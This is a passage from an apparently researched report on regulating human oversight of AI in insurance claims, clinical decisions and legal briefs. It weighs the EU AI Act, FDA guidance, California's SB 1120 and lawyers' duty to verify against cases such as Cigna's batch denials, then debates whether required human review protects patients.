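| EU AI Act, Article 14 | 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Developers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop them. |
| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance on decision support | January 2026 | Software can avoid regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. |
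| California's SB 1120 | January 2025 | Only a physician or another competent licensed professional may decide that care is medically unnecessary, after considering the patient's history and circumstances. |
| Lawyers' duty to verify | Long-standing; the American Bar Association applied it to generative AI in July 2024 | In federal court, a lawyer's signature certifies a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law. |

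Article 14 of the EU AI Act describes good oversight better than the other rules do, though EU lawmakers have postponed its original start date of August 2026. Article 26 adds that organisations using high-risk AI must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. A doctor who signs 50 refusals in ten seconds without seeing a file would fall far short of that standard.

The EU AI Act might not have covered most of these cases even if they had happened in Europe. It doesn't count software that only follows rules written by people as AI, so it would probably exclude Cigna's list. Its high-risk uses include pricing health insurance but don't clearly include refusing a private claim. They also include AI that helps judges, but not AI that helps lawyers write briefs. A European version of WISeR would probably count as high-risk, because the Act covers decisions about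 eligibility for public healthcare benefits. Article 14 would then require that clinicians be able to override the AI, but it wouldn't change what the company earns from a refusal.

The FDA's guidance would not have prevented any of the four, since it covers software that advises clinicians about treatment, not software that processes claims or writes briefs. It is relevant because it treats the possibility of expert review as a reason for less regulation. Goodman and Morgan (2026), in *After FDA’s pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, expect that many generative AI tools will therefore reach clinics without FDA vetting. But a clinician who can check a recommendation may still miss the error, as most of the doctors in Biro and colleagues' experiment did.

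SB 1120 fits the Cigna case most closely because it covers algorithms and other software as well as AI, and applies to reviews after treatment. A doctor who never opens the file can't have considered the patient's history, so batch signing would break the law. But California already required insurers to investigate claims thoroughly and fairly when Cigna's doctors were signing in batches. The new wording is more specific, but sets no minimum review time and doesn't require insurers to publish their review times. To enforce it, a regulator would have to ask for the access logs, which would show whether anyone had opened the file.

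The law probably wouldn't reach nH Predict, because federal law overrides many state rules for Medicare Advantage plans. That is why the Minnesota judge dismissed several of the plaintiffs' claims. Artificer Health's *The Federal AI Prior Authorization Paradox* reports that three of the WISeR states, Washington, Texas and Arizona, have laws against refusals by AI alone. Such a law is weaker than SB 1120 if it requires only that a person take part, because Cigna's process, in which a doctor signed each refusal, would meet that requirement.

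Lawyers already had a duty to verify in 2023, and *Mata* would not have happened if LoDuca had followed it. Some courts have since made the duty more specific. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new state court rule that requires filings to include verification that the cited authorities "exist and are accurately cited". This is easier to follow than a general duty of care, and the other side can check whether it was met. Lawyers still need to verify when they use specialist software. The library cites a 2025 article in which leading AI tools for legal research invented or misstated material in 17–33% of answers, though newer tools may do better. A lawyer who confirms only that a case exists can still misdescribe what it decided, and Charlotin's database records misrepresented material separately from fabricated material.

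All four cases involved a promise or a legal duty that a qualified person would make the decision. None of those promises or duties required the organisation to show, before anyone complained, that its reviewers were catching errors.

### Does required oversight protect anyone?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people can't reliably provide the oversight the policies require. He argued that such requirements can do harm by making flawed algorithms look safe enough to adopt and by shifting responsibility from agencies and vendors to the people overseeing the algorithms. He proposed that agencies first justify using an algorithm, with evidence that people can oversee it in the proposed way, and then submit their case to public review.

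In a Lancet viewpoint on healthcare, Abulibdeh and colleagues similarly argue that human oversight is "symbolic reassurance" (summary reproduced in Pakenham-Walsh, 2026, *Who's really in the loop?*). They say that clinicians lack the time to question AI outputs, and that a single reviewer can't see harms that fall on particular groups of patients. They want the organisations that build and deploy AI to carry more of the liability, and communities to have the authority to suspend harmful systems. Toro-Tobon and colleagues object that the current approach makes doctors the "final guarantors" of software they didn't build.

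The American Medical Association published a framework in August 2026 that keeps doctors central to care. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) quotes the association's chief executive, John Whyte, who doubts that anyone with chest pain would want "to be treated by an LLM". The association represents doctors, so it has an obvious interest in this conclusion, and patients' preferences don't show that doctors catch the AI's errors.

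A better argument for its position is that requiring a physician to decide gives patients something to enforce. The case against UnitedHealth survived because the company had promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. Cigna's 1.2 seconds were a scandal because the public expected a doctor to read the file. If insurers could lawfully let software refuse claims, the same records would show only that the software was fast. A physician can also examine the patient and learn information the AI didn't have, and Penda's clinicians sometimes had good reasons to dismiss an alert.

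Critics such as Green can answer that this kind of enforcement comes too late and reaches too few people. The UnitedHealth case is three years old, and nobody has yet ruled on what the physicians did. Meanwhile, officials cite the presence of a reviewer to justify going ahead, as Utah did when its medical board objected to automated prescription renewals. The critics have the stronger case here because they want evidence before deployment, when a bad review process can still be changed. But their evidence doesn't show that removing the reviewer would be safer. In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists read every mammogram, and the programme found more cancers than it did without AI.

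Some doctors would go much further than Green. In a JAMA opinion piece described by Owens, the former White House adviser Zeke Emanuel and his co-authors argue that autonomous AI will probably be ready for some medical tasks by 2030 and that keeping people in the loop may make care worse. That could be true for tasks on which reviewers introduce more errors than they correct. Removing the reviewer would also remove the person who now takes the blame. Owens notes that liability for an AI's errors remains largely unaddressed, so before a hospital dropped the doctor's signature, it would need to know who would compensate patients harmed by the AI.
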